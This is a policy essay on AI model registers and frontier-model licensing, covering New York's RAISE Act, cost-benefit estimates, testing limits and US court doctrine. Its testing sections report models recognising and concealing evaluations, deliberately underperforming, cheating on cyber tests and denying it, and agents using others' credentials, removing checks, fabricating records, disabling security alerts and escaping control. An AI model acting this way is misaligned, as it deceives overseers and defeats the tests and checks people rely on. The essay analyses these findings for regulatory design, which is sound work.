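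A register could give licence reviewers something to compare a new model with. If a new model answers 60% of a set of hard virology questions, a reviewer who has never seen another model's score may find that alarming and refuse the licence. If the register shows that eight models already on sale scored between 55% and 65%, she can see that refusing this one would protect almost nobody. Hadfield expects this kind of overview to be one of the register's main benefits.

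The value of the filings depends on what the government would have done without them. If it was going to license strong models anyway, the filings are worth $396 million per model because they cut wrongful refusals from 5% to 1%. Without the filings, the licence would have done more harm than good, so a more sensible government wouldn't have required one. For that government, the filings are worth $199 million, the gain from a licence that they make worthwhile.

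A smaller improvement might be worth nothing. If the filings cut wrongful refusals only to 4%, the licence still loses $98 million, so the sensible government still doesn't introduce one. The licence becomes worthwhile only when wrongful refusals fall to about 3%. For a yes-or-no decision like this one, information helps only if it is good enough to change the answer, though supporters of registration often write as if every extra fact helps a little.

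False filings could make a licence cost more than it saves. Suppose reviewers trust what developers tell them, and so wrongly refuse only 1% of safe models but also catch only 20% of dangerous ones instead of 50%. The licence then prevents $160 million of harm instead of $400 million, and loses $41 million overall. Penalties for lying and some independent check on the filings are therefore worth paying for. New York's register has the penalties from the start, but the act leaves outside checks mostly to the developers' own frameworks.

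### Too many entries

Critics worry that a register could fill with thousands of weak models and hide the few that matter. McKernon and colleagues share this worry, which is why they favor a high threshold for registration.

The main constraint is the time officials need to read filings. An official who spent two days on each filing would need about 96 working days to cover the 48 or so new models expected above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028. If the register covered all 2.96 million repositories on Hugging Face, about 270 officials would need a full year to spend ten minutes on each.

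Software could sort a long register by training compute so that the largest models are easy to find, but an obscure small model trained on data about toxins would end up at the bottom. A compute threshold is no better, because it would leave that model off the register entirely. McKernon and colleagues therefore pay special attention to models trained for dangerous fields, such as biotechnology or nuclear security, even when they are small. Registering these models along with those above a compute threshold would keep the register short and include some of the models that a threshold alone would exclude. This approach would still depend on developers disclosing what they had trained their models to do.

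The EU's register of chemicals shows how a government can manage a much longer list. Anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year has to register it and supply safety data. Only substances of high concern need special authorisation. The authority gives most entries little attention and concentrates on the substances identified as dangerous from the data. AI tests are much less reliable than toxicology, so a regulator couldn't yet identify dangerous models with the same confidence.

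Length matters less for a register that people use as a directory, because they look up single entries instead of reading it all. A register of AI agents could have millions of entries and still help someone find out whom to sue, if each entry was accurate and cheap to make.

### Secrets and thieves

A register of frontier models would put the industry's most valuable secrets in one place. Rivals might want to know what data a competitor used, and foreign governments how it trained the model. McKernon and colleagues add that some training techniques could help careless or hostile groups build dangerous models, and that leaks could intensify the race between companies.

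Proponents of registration would keep the database secure and confidential, and collect only what officials need. Governments already hold companies' tax returns and other commercial secrets. But a tax return is useful mostly to a company's competitors, while a detailed account of how to train a frontier model would be useful to an intelligence service that could spend years trying to steal it. A new office with a small staff is also an easier target than a developer with its own security team.

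A register is safest when it holds nothing worth stealing. New York's registration form comes close to that, but it also gives officials almost no information about AI. Technical details that make a filing more useful to a reviewer also make it more useful to a thief, so regulators have to decide item by item what to collect. Total training compute and test scores seem worth collecting because they help officials compare models without revealing how to build them. The case for collecting details of a model's design is much weaker, and officials who need them could read them at the developer's offices.

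### From register to licence

Events in New York give some support to Friedman's warning that registration leads to licensing. At the end of October 2026, two months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, one of its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced a much stronger successor with Assemblymember Jordan Wright. StateScoop reports that the bill would let the office that runs the register limit the computing power developers use for training and for automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a model's deployment in the state, and developers would need independent examiners, licensed by the state, to assess their safety practices.

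The bill isn't law, and even if it passed, developers wouldn't have to apply for permission. But a power to cap how much computing a company uses is close to a licence condition.

The register can hardly have caused this, because it had collected few if any filings by then. Gounardes and his allies were responding to incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. But the first law had created an office to which the second bill could assign the new powers. Legislators would probably have found it harder to propose those powers if they had also needed to set up an agency.

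China's rules moved from registration toward licensing. At first, providers filed basic details after publishing an algorithm. By 2024, as Hadfield notes, a draft standard for licensing AI models required them to answer a set share of official test questions "correctly". A government that wants to control what people read has its own reasons to move from filing to permission, so China's example is only weak evidence of what a democracy would do.

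Supporters of registers are inconsistent about what registers should lead to. McKernon and colleagues deny that their proposed register is a "foot in the door" and recommend against attaching a licence to it, yet they list licensing, restricted access and compulsory off switches among the measures a register could make possible. Hadfield and colleagues openly call registration a foundation for licensing where policymakers see the need.

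Under Hadfield's latest version of the proposal, customers would have to check that a model was registered. She argues that officials could therefore "rapidly halt" its deployment by suspending the registration if they detected a serious enough risk. This amounts to licensing, because a developer whose filings were complete and honest could still lose its customers if an official thought the model was dangerous. It might be a good idea, since the authority would not have to review every model and could still act in an emergency. But it brings back the danger of wrongful refusals, and one mistaken suspension could cut off millions of users within minutes.

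A legislature that wanted a register without licensing could let officials suspend an entry only for missing or false information. Stopping a model for safety reasons would then require a court order or a new law. A later legislature could remove these limits and introduce licensing, but supporters of licensing would have to argue for it openly, and by then the filings might show whether they were right.

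### A register in every state

A developer operating across the United States already faces several sets of rules. It must report a serious incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, and Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) compares the New York and California laws and shows that only New York's includes a registration programme and only California's protects whistleblowers. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation, and the administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

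Filling in the same form for several states would be irritating but cost developers little, while the fees could add up faster. If ten states each set up an office as expensive as New York's and charged the cost to the same five developers, those developers would pay $104 million a year in total, or about $21 million each. The public would get very little from the other nine offices, because they would all be studying the same companies.

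States could avoid much of this by accepting each other's filings, as McKernon and colleagues suggest for national registers. New York's law already has a limited version for incident reports. If a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as the state's, the office can let developers follow the federal rule and send New York a copy. The act has no similar arrangement for registration, and no federal register exists for New York to recognise. The complaint about a patchwork supports replacing state registers with a single national one much better than it supports having no register.

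## The case for and against licensing frontier models

Unlike a register, a licensing authority can keep a model off the market or, under some schemes, stop the company from training it.

The case for licensing frontier models took its present form in 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* points out that dangerous abilities can appear in a new model without anyone expecting or noticing them, and that developers struggle to prevent misuse once many people have access. Models also spread through theft, publication and imitation to people who can remove the safeguards. Fines for such harms come too late, so the paper suggests checking models first, as governments do with airliners and medicines.

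"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) supports licensing only for the riskiest AI work, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seem inadequate. This is a more conditional proposal than critics sometimes suggest. The paper cautions that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, argues that it is time to require an independent review of every frontier model before its public release, and to ban the release of any model that fails. He accepts that AI catastrophes are still theoretical, but says the hacking abilities that could cause one already exist. Under his proposal, any decision to block a model would have a time limit, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before the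 general public.

Sexton's requirement applies to release. Anderljung and colleagues also considered a licence to develop, which a company would need before starting a large training run. The licence could require protection against theft, a record of safety incidents and a risk assessment. They found precedents in two other fields. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens must register, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

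The argument for either licence depends on four claims:

1. Some new models will have dangerous abilities that their developers won't contain unless the law makes them.
2. Tests before release can find those abilities.
3. Refusing a licence prevents the harm.
4. A government agency can run the scheme competently and lawfully.

### Whether developers contain dangerous abilities

Much more evidence of dangerous abilities exists now than in 2023. The UK government's AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 leading systems by December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they matched or surpassed human experts in a growing number of fields.

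Some models also do things that nobody asked for. In the attack on Hugging Face by escaped AI agents, OpenAI's models had become fixed on solving a cybersecurity test and tried to get information about it, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. In one case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security notifications because it took the instruction to include them.

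Guha and colleagues are more sceptical about biological weapons. They recall that in 2010, when scientists announced a cell with a synthetic genome, Congress held a hearing and commentators feared that amateurs would soon be making viruses at home. The feared attacks didn't happen. When a later study reported that chatbots had given students pointers on starting a pandemic, Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Anderljung and colleagues agree that an ability should count as dangerous only if the model significantly adds to what people could do without it. The Wikipedia comparison tested what chatbots could do in 2023, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

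Developers have also improved their safeguards without a licensing law. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is progress, but having to spend several hours won't deter a determined criminal group.

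The claim therefore seems sound for hacking and for agents that go beyond their instructions. It is less certain for biological weapons, where Guha and colleagues think controlling laboratories and materials might achieve more. In several of these cases, the developers seem to have been surprised rather than careless. A licence would have helped only if the government's tests had found problems that the developers' own tests had missed.

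### Whether tests can find the danger

Several licensing proposals take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes the FDA's system, which it calls approval regulation, work. Under this system, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company can proceed. Because the regulator can refuse, it can influence how companies test, and companies have a reason to test more than they otherwise would. Companies also want a good reputation with the regulator because they will need its approval for their next product. This incentive could be strong in AI, where developers release new models every few months.

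AI fits other parts of the drug approval system badly. A drug is the same molecule in every pill, so regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. Fine-tuning or new software can change what an AI model does, so results from one version may not apply to the next. Drug researchers also know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. Carpenter and Ezell find no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk for AI. They compare AI testing to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

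Rare harms make testing harder still. A trial with 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of revealing a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If an AI model did something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 3,000 tasks would have only about a 3% chance of revealing it. But if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, the harm would happen about ten times a day. Testers can improve their odds by trying to provoke the harm, but only if they have thought of it.

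Guha and colleagues add that good safety tests imitate how people use a product. Car crash tests, for example, copy common accidents. But a general-purpose model has no particular task, and its developer may not know most of its uses when training ends.

*Certified Safe* offers a partial answer, a detailed design based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer planning to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP would apply before training. It would describe the model, its security and its planned use, and forecast the model's abilities at several points in training. During training, the developer would test saved copies of the model against those forecasts. If the model far exceeded them, the regulator could demand stronger security or pause the training. A developer would have reason to forecast honestly, because a high forecast would mean paying for unnecessary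 safeguards and a low one could lead to a pause.

During training, the regulator and the developer would also agree on a list of requirements for that particular model, with a test for each. Aviation rules of this kind are specific. At one stage of take-off, for instance, a twin-engine plane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Regulators write extra requirements for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. A developer whose model passed every test would receive a certificate setting out where and how it could use the model.

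The forecasts seem to be the best part of this plan, because a model that greatly exceeds its forecast is a warning sign even if nobody knows what to test for. But no one can yet write the AI equivalent of the 1.2% rule, and *Certified Safe* describes demonstrating safety as one of the most troubling obstacles. Aircraft certification has failed too. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing and the FAA had misjudged a new piece of flight-control software, the sort of novel feature the extra requirements are supposed to cover.

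### Models that know they are being tested

Unlike a plane under inspection, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Infobae reports that OpenAI says its models get better at recognising tests with each generation, because stronger models more easily notice artificial data or obstacles that look planted. This is a serious problem for a regulator because, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

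Testers can't rely on a model to disclose that it has recognized a test. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

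The worst possibility for a licensing authority is that a dangerous model behaves well until it is licensed. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI systems, warns that a model able both to deceive and to recognise tests might do this. According to Kumari, Anthropic also says that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, whether or not a person told it to.

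Safety tests can also understate how well models behave in real use. The researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. References to being evaluated appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

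Success depended most on what a model thought the test was measuring. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, apparently because they took the warnings for a trick. The test cases and real cases were only roughly matched, and six models are a small sample. Still, the study suggests that a regulator could refuse to license a model for behaviour that would be much rarer in real use.

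Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI tested five leading models in 475 runs each, and all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online or probing the testing software. When asked, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitoring may have missed some attempts.

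These problems weaken the case for licensing, but tests can be quite unreliable and still be worth having. In the earlier calculation for one strong model, the review caught half of dangerous models and wrongly refused 1% of safe ones. If the review caught only a quarter of dangerous models and the other numbers stayed the same, the licence would break even.

But most refusals would be mistakes. Out of 1,000 strong models, ten would be dangerous. The review would catch five of them and also refuse about ten of the 990 safe ones. Licensing would still be worthwhile on those numbers, because one dangerous model does so much harm, but an agency that was wrong in two out of three refusals might not keep its powers for long. A licence also wouldn't guarantee safety, since passing the review would only lower the chance that a model was dangerous from 1% to about 0.5%.

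### Whether refusal prevents the harm

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that other people will build a similar model anyway. Criminals won't apply for licences, so a government would have to watch data centres for unlicensed training. As training gets cheaper, it would have to watch more of them, in more countries. Narayanan and Kapoor think licensing could gain "a few years" at most.

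The cost of training an image-recognition program to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, costs halve about every 15 months, and a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about eight and a half years. At the faster rate that Gundlach and colleagues assume for chips and algorithms together, the same drop would take a little over three years.

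Rivals with large budgets don't have to wait for costs to fall that far. Open-weight models have often caught up with the best closed ones in less than a year, and some of the strongest come from China, where an American licence has no force. An American regulator could stop companies in the United States from offering such a model to customers, but would find it very hard to stop people from downloading it. Guha and colleagues expect companies to evade licensing as they evade export controls, by altering their products to stay outside the rules.

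Other countries might adopt similar rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation was once weaker than American regulation but became stricter, and many observers now consider it the stricter of the two. But that took decades, which is far too slow for AI.

Refusing release also leaves the model on the developer's computers, where someone could steal it, and a public refusal would show thieves which models are worth stealing. The developer could also keep using the model for its own work, where an agent might switch off security alerts as the one at OpenAI did. A development licence does more to address both problems. *Certified Safe* proposes allowing training only in data centres secure enough for the model's expected abilities, though it accepts that even heavy spending on security might not keep out a determined foreign government.

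The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a delay can be valuable if people use it to prepare. Software companies could use a powerful hacking model to find and fix weaknesses before criminals get anything similar. Anderljung and colleagues also want DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would make it harder to use a model's advice on pathogens.

In the earlier example where unlicensed models caught up after a year, the licence lost $161 million, assuming nobody used the year to prepare. The licence would break even if defenders used that year to avert about 45% of the $360 million of harm that it didn't prevent.

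That may be realistic for hacking, since software companies can often fix a known flaw within weeks. Hospitals and water companies may take much longer to install the fix. But defenders need the model itself to find the flaws, so a complete refusal could waste much of the delay. Sexton's plan to give defenders early access would make much better use of the time.

A delay is worth less when no one knows what to prepare for, or when preparation takes decades. Refusing to license a model does little when a comparable model is already available, so the claim that refusal prevents harm is strongest while a model remains clearly ahead of all others.

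### Whether an agency could do the job

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that developers choose to submit. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and considers that too little for systematic testing. If a thorough review cost $2 million, as assumed earlier, the budget would pay for seven reviews a year. The forecasts implied about 17 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, which would cost $34 million to review, and 34 in 2028, which would cost $68 million.

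Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. That would be cheap compared with the harm from even one disaster, and it would probably be enough if the number of models stayed near the forecasts. Hiring may be a bigger problem than money, because an examiner who can test a frontier model could also work for the company that built it. Anderljung and colleagues warn that an agency without its own experts comes to depend on the companies it regulates. They suggest making regulators wait before they can join those companies, and regularly rotating them between roles within the agency.

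Other regulators are much larger. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies. Even the FDA has trouble making companies keep their promises. Companies had agreed to carry out 85 studies on drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26.

Updates would add to the workload. Developers often change their models to fix faults or add abilities, and Guha and colleagues ask when a change is large enough to require a new licence. Requiring one for every change would make urgent repairs wait for approval, but requiring none would let a developer obtain a licence for a weak model and then improve it. The FDA, which had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, is testing a compromise in which a company describes certain future changes in its application and can then make them without further approval. This might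 work for safety repairs to a frontier model, but it would be harder to use for new abilities, which developers often can't predict.

A competent regulator also has to decide fairly. Sexton says the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 followed not a systematic review but a report from another company that had found a way around the model's safeguards. He worries that decisions like this depend, or appear to depend, on a developer's relationship with the White House. A licensing law could set standards and require written reasons for decisions, but it would also give future presidents a permanent power they might use for purposes other than safety.

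### What American courts might allow

American courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission before speech, which lawyers call prior restraints. Whether this affects AI licences depends partly on whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges held that the source code of an encryption program was speech and that the government's export licensing rules for it were unconstitutional. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the constitution protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

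It is uncertain whether model weights would get the same protection. A programmer can read source code to learn what its developer thinks, but no one can do that with a model's billions of numbers. Courts have also given the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. A licensing rule based on whether a model could break into a power network would therefore have a fairly good chance of surviving in court, but one based on the model's political opinions, or on whether it spread "misinformation", would probably have a poor chance.

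If courts did treat releasing a model as speech, the licensing procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reviewed a law requiring cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. It held that the board must decide quickly and that the board, not the cinema, must go to court to justify a ban. A law that gave an AI authority unlimited time to decide would be hard to reconcile with that ruling.

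The authority would also need a law that clearly allows it to license models. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political importance. Deciding which frontier models Americans can use is probably one of those decisions, so relying on an older law to cover AI licences would be risky.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally give a company written notice and a chance to fix the problem before withdrawing its licence. The agency can skip these steps when public safety requires faster action, so an emergency suspension would be possible. Courts can also overturn decisions that an agency hasn't properly explained.

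A developer could find it difficult to challenge a licence refusal if the evidence is a secret test. The authority may want to keep its tests secret because developers can train their models to pass published ones. It could show the test to a judge in private, or to independent experts with security clearance, but the developer would still be arguing against evidence it couldn't fully see.

Licensing is still possible. A narrow law with short deadlines, written reasons and a quick appeal would have a much better chance than a general power to refuse unsafe models. However, the short deadlines would leave less time for tests that are already unreliable.

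### Designs between a full licence and none

Several designs would give the government some control over release without requiring it to approve or reject every model. An important difference is what happens when the regulator runs out of time or staff.

| Design | If the regulator does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licence with conditions | The model stays off the market | Conditions are hard to enforce once weights are public |
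| Approval by default | The developer can release on a set date | A slow agency lets dangerous models through |
| Licensed private auditors | The developer can release, unless the law requires the auditor's approval | Developers pay the auditors |
| Minimum standards, no prior approval | The developer can release | Penalties may come after the harm |

Anderljung and colleagues illustrate how conditions could tighten as risk rises. A model with no severe risks would face no extra limits. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer might have to restrict who could obtain the weights and watch for problems for about 12 months. A model with both severe risks and safe uses might be available only to customers who had proved their identity. Only a model with severe risks that no one could control would stay off the market.

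Wrongly imposing conditions on a safe model can cost less than wrongly refusing it. When the authority wrongly refused 5% of safe strong models, those mistakes cost $495 million and the licence produced a net loss of $197 million. If the authority instead imposed conditions that removed a fifth of a model's value, the mistakes would cost $99 million. The licence would then produce a net gain of $199 million if the conditions prevented as much harm as refusal, and it would break even if they prevented just over half as much. But conditions would do little to prevent harm from an open-weight model after release, because anyone with a copy could ignore them.

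The history of American drug law shows the strengths and weaknesses of approval by default. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year with a law that gave the FDA only 60 days to block an unsafe drug before it was approved by default. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials showing that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

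A deadline would protect AI developers from indefinite delay and might satisfy the courts. But if CAISI could review only seven of 17 models in time, the other ten would go on sale without a review, whereas under a full licence they would have to wait, even if they were harmless. Letting the agency ask a court for more time would help with a particularly worrying model, though it wouldn't make up for a lack of staff.

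Private auditors could add staff faster than the government can. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have the government license private auditors, called "independent verification organizations," to check developers' safety claims. An auditor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. The bill wouldn't license the models themselves, and Sexton objects that neither an auditor nor an official would have to decide, before release, whether a model should reach the public.

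He also fears that auditors paid by AI companies would approve whatever those companies wanted. The 737 MAX illustrates this risk too, because the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The government could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor for each model and paying it from a levy on all developers. Leaving the final order to the Secretary exposes the scheme to more political pressure than letting a private company ban a rival's or client's product, but it is probably easier to defend in court.

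Minimum standards would be the easiest of these designs to defend in court, because the developer wouldn't need permission to release a model. The law could require tests, security and a way to withdraw a model quickly. A regulator could publicise violations, fine the company or, as American law allows in finance, bar people from running such a company. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest repeating a lighter risk assessment every three months, since users may discover new abilities after release. But a regulator without a veto would lack some of the influence over testing that Carpenter and Ezell see in the FDA's system, and a company close to bankruptcy might not fear a fine.

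Standards backed by an emergency power to suspend a model could work fairly well for closed models, but they are much weaker for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The case for requiring approval before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models with dangerous abilities that no other available model has. But the developers of those models also have the best claim that release is speech, and if a foreign developer soon publishes a similar model, refusing approval will have achieved only a short delay.

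## What licensing costs and who pays

Licensing has five costs: preparing and reviewing applications, delay, wrongful refusals, weaker competition, and the power it gives officials. The earlier calculation for a single model included the first three but not the last two, which are harder to measure.

| Cost | Who pays | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and reviewing applications | Developers, and taxpayers or other fee payers | The number of applications |
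| Delay | Developers and their customers | The value of the few important models, and the days lost |
| Wrongful refusal | Developers and their customers | The value of the few, and the error rate |
| Weaker competition | Customers and would-be rivals | The size of the market, and how many newcomers give up |
| Power of officials | Anyone who depends on their decisions | The value of the few |

Tern's model earns $900 million a year, or about $2.5 million a day. The $2 million review assumed earlier equals about 19 hours of sales, while a 30-day wait costs $74 million in sales. If 17 models a year each waited 30 days and earned as much as Tern's, the reviews would cost $34 million and the waiting would cost about $1.3 billion in lost sales. A government that wants cheaper licensing should try to shorten the queue, even if it has to pay for more reviewers.

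Lost sales overstate the harm, since customers can keep using an older model and some will buy the new one a month later. But frontier models go out of date quickly. If a rival overtakes Tern's model after a year, Tern can't make up for the month it waited by selling the model for longer.

A review doesn't always cause delay. If officials test the model in May, while Tern is still running its own tests, the review doesn't hold up a June release.

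Officials also have more power when the model they can veto is more valuable. A veto over Tern's model could be worth a great deal to an official's superiors or to Tern's competitors, while a veto over a model with twelve users gives the official almost nothing to bargain with.

### What existing rules have cost

No one has run an open licensing scheme for frontier models, so the best figures come from other rules. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would need another €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The supporting study, by Renda and colleagues (2021), estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. These estimates are for systems like software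 that sorts job applications, and testing a frontier model would cost far more.

Medicines provide better evidence on delay. *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) puts the cost of each approved drug at about $2.6 billion, including the cost of failed drugs. Companies spent $1.4 billion of that, and the other $1.2 billion was the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Careful companies would do much of this research without a regulator, so the FDA is responsible for only part of the cost.

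After Congress tightened the drug law in 1962, the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to isolate the law's effect and blamed it for most of the fall. But drug research also became less productive in Britain over the same years, though less sharply, so the law probably explains only some of the US fall.

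In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the resulting faster approvals saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. This is a strong argument for paying for enough reviewers, but a weaker one for hurrying them when a single mistake could be catastrophic, because no withdrawn drug could have done that much damage.

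Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk medical device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the next one. The novelty of the technology explained little of this delay, but waits became shorter once the FDA published guidelines on what it wanted to see. Small companies were less likely to go first. Frontier developers would often be in the first company's position, because each new generation of models can raise questions that no reviewer has answered.

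### Small developers

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Setting up a quality-management system for €330,000 would take a third of a year's revenue from a company that earns €1 million a year, and 0.03% from one that earns €1 billion.

Waiting for approval is likely to hurt a frontier start-up more than the paperwork. Suppose it has raised $300 million, spends $25 million a month and has nothing to sell until its first model comes out. A three-month wait would cost it $75 million, a quarter of its funds. Tern could keep selling its old model during those months. If the authority refused to approve their new models, the start-up might have to close, while Tern would have a year of poor results.

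A revenue threshold, like the $500 million one in California and New York, spares start-ups below it the paperwork and the wait for a licence, but it also leaves their models unchecked. This exemption makes sense when the duties are mostly paperwork, but much less so when a licence is meant to keep dangerous models off the market.

A subsidy keeps the review in place but has someone else pay for it. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review an application for a new drug with clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Paying for ten start-ups' reviews at $2 million each would cost $20 million a year. That would help a start-up financially, but it would still lose three months. The authority could help it more by keeping some reviewers free for first-time applicants, which would cost little as long as few start-ups reached the frontier.

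### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Critics say licensing shields the leading companies from competition. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than start-ups can. He also expects licensed companies to make their products more alike to meet the same requirements, leaving them fewer ways to compete. He says economists were less surprised than most when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, although he accepts that Altman's worries about safety are genuine.

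Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, worried more about political power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model won't do harm, because its users decide what to do with it. A regulator that demanded such a guarantee would have to keep the models themselves away from the public. Governments and a few large companies would have the full versions, and everyone else would use restricted products. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep the models open, so that more people could study them and build defences.

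If licensing mainly helped the leading AI companies, one would expect them to want it. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft did, but Google and IBM didn't. In 2026 OpenAI complained about the government's handling of GPT-5.6, but an OpenAI executive also told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. These positions are compatible, since a company can welcome a predictable rule that also covers its rivals while disliking an unpredictable one that delays its own launch. We can't infer a law's effects from a company's motives, because a licence could be good for both OpenAI and the public.

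Supporters of licensing can reply that few companies can train a frontier model anyway. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States. A company that can spend $100 million on a training run can also afford a $2 million application, which adds 2% to the cost.

This is a good reply for now, but new developers do enter the field. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. A fixed compute threshold would also cover poorer companies as chips improve. At the rate of chip improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assume, the $100 million run would cost about $19 million after five years, and the same application would add 11% to that cost.

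A second reply is that some market power may do little harm. Suppose licensing let the remaining developers raise prices by 5% in a market with $10 billion of sales, and customers bought 5% less. Customers would be nearly $500 million worse off, but most of that would be a transfer to the developers. Society as a whole would lose only the value of the uses that people gave up, which economists approximate as ½ × 5% × 5% × $10 billion, or $12.5 million. That is much less than the $199 million net gain from licensing one strong model in the earlier example. If having fewer competitors also reduced the pressure to release first, licensing might even make the remaining developers more careful.

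The calculation leaves out products that nobody invents because a start-up never launched, which may be the largest loss in a young industry. It also leaves out competition, which limits the damage from a regulator's mistakes because customers who lose one model can switch to another.

The objection that licensing favours incumbents therefore seems fairly weak against a licence with a high threshold, a modest fee and a firm deadline. It is much stronger when the wait is long or unpredictable, or when approval depends on knowing the right people.

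### An order that disclaimed licensing

Events in the United States in 2026 provide the first real evidence about frontier models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would help officials choose those partners.

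An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected it because he was worried about innovation. If the whole period counted as delay, cutting it from 90 days to 30 would save a company like Tern about $148 million per model. But Just Security points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, and that the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have a model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer.

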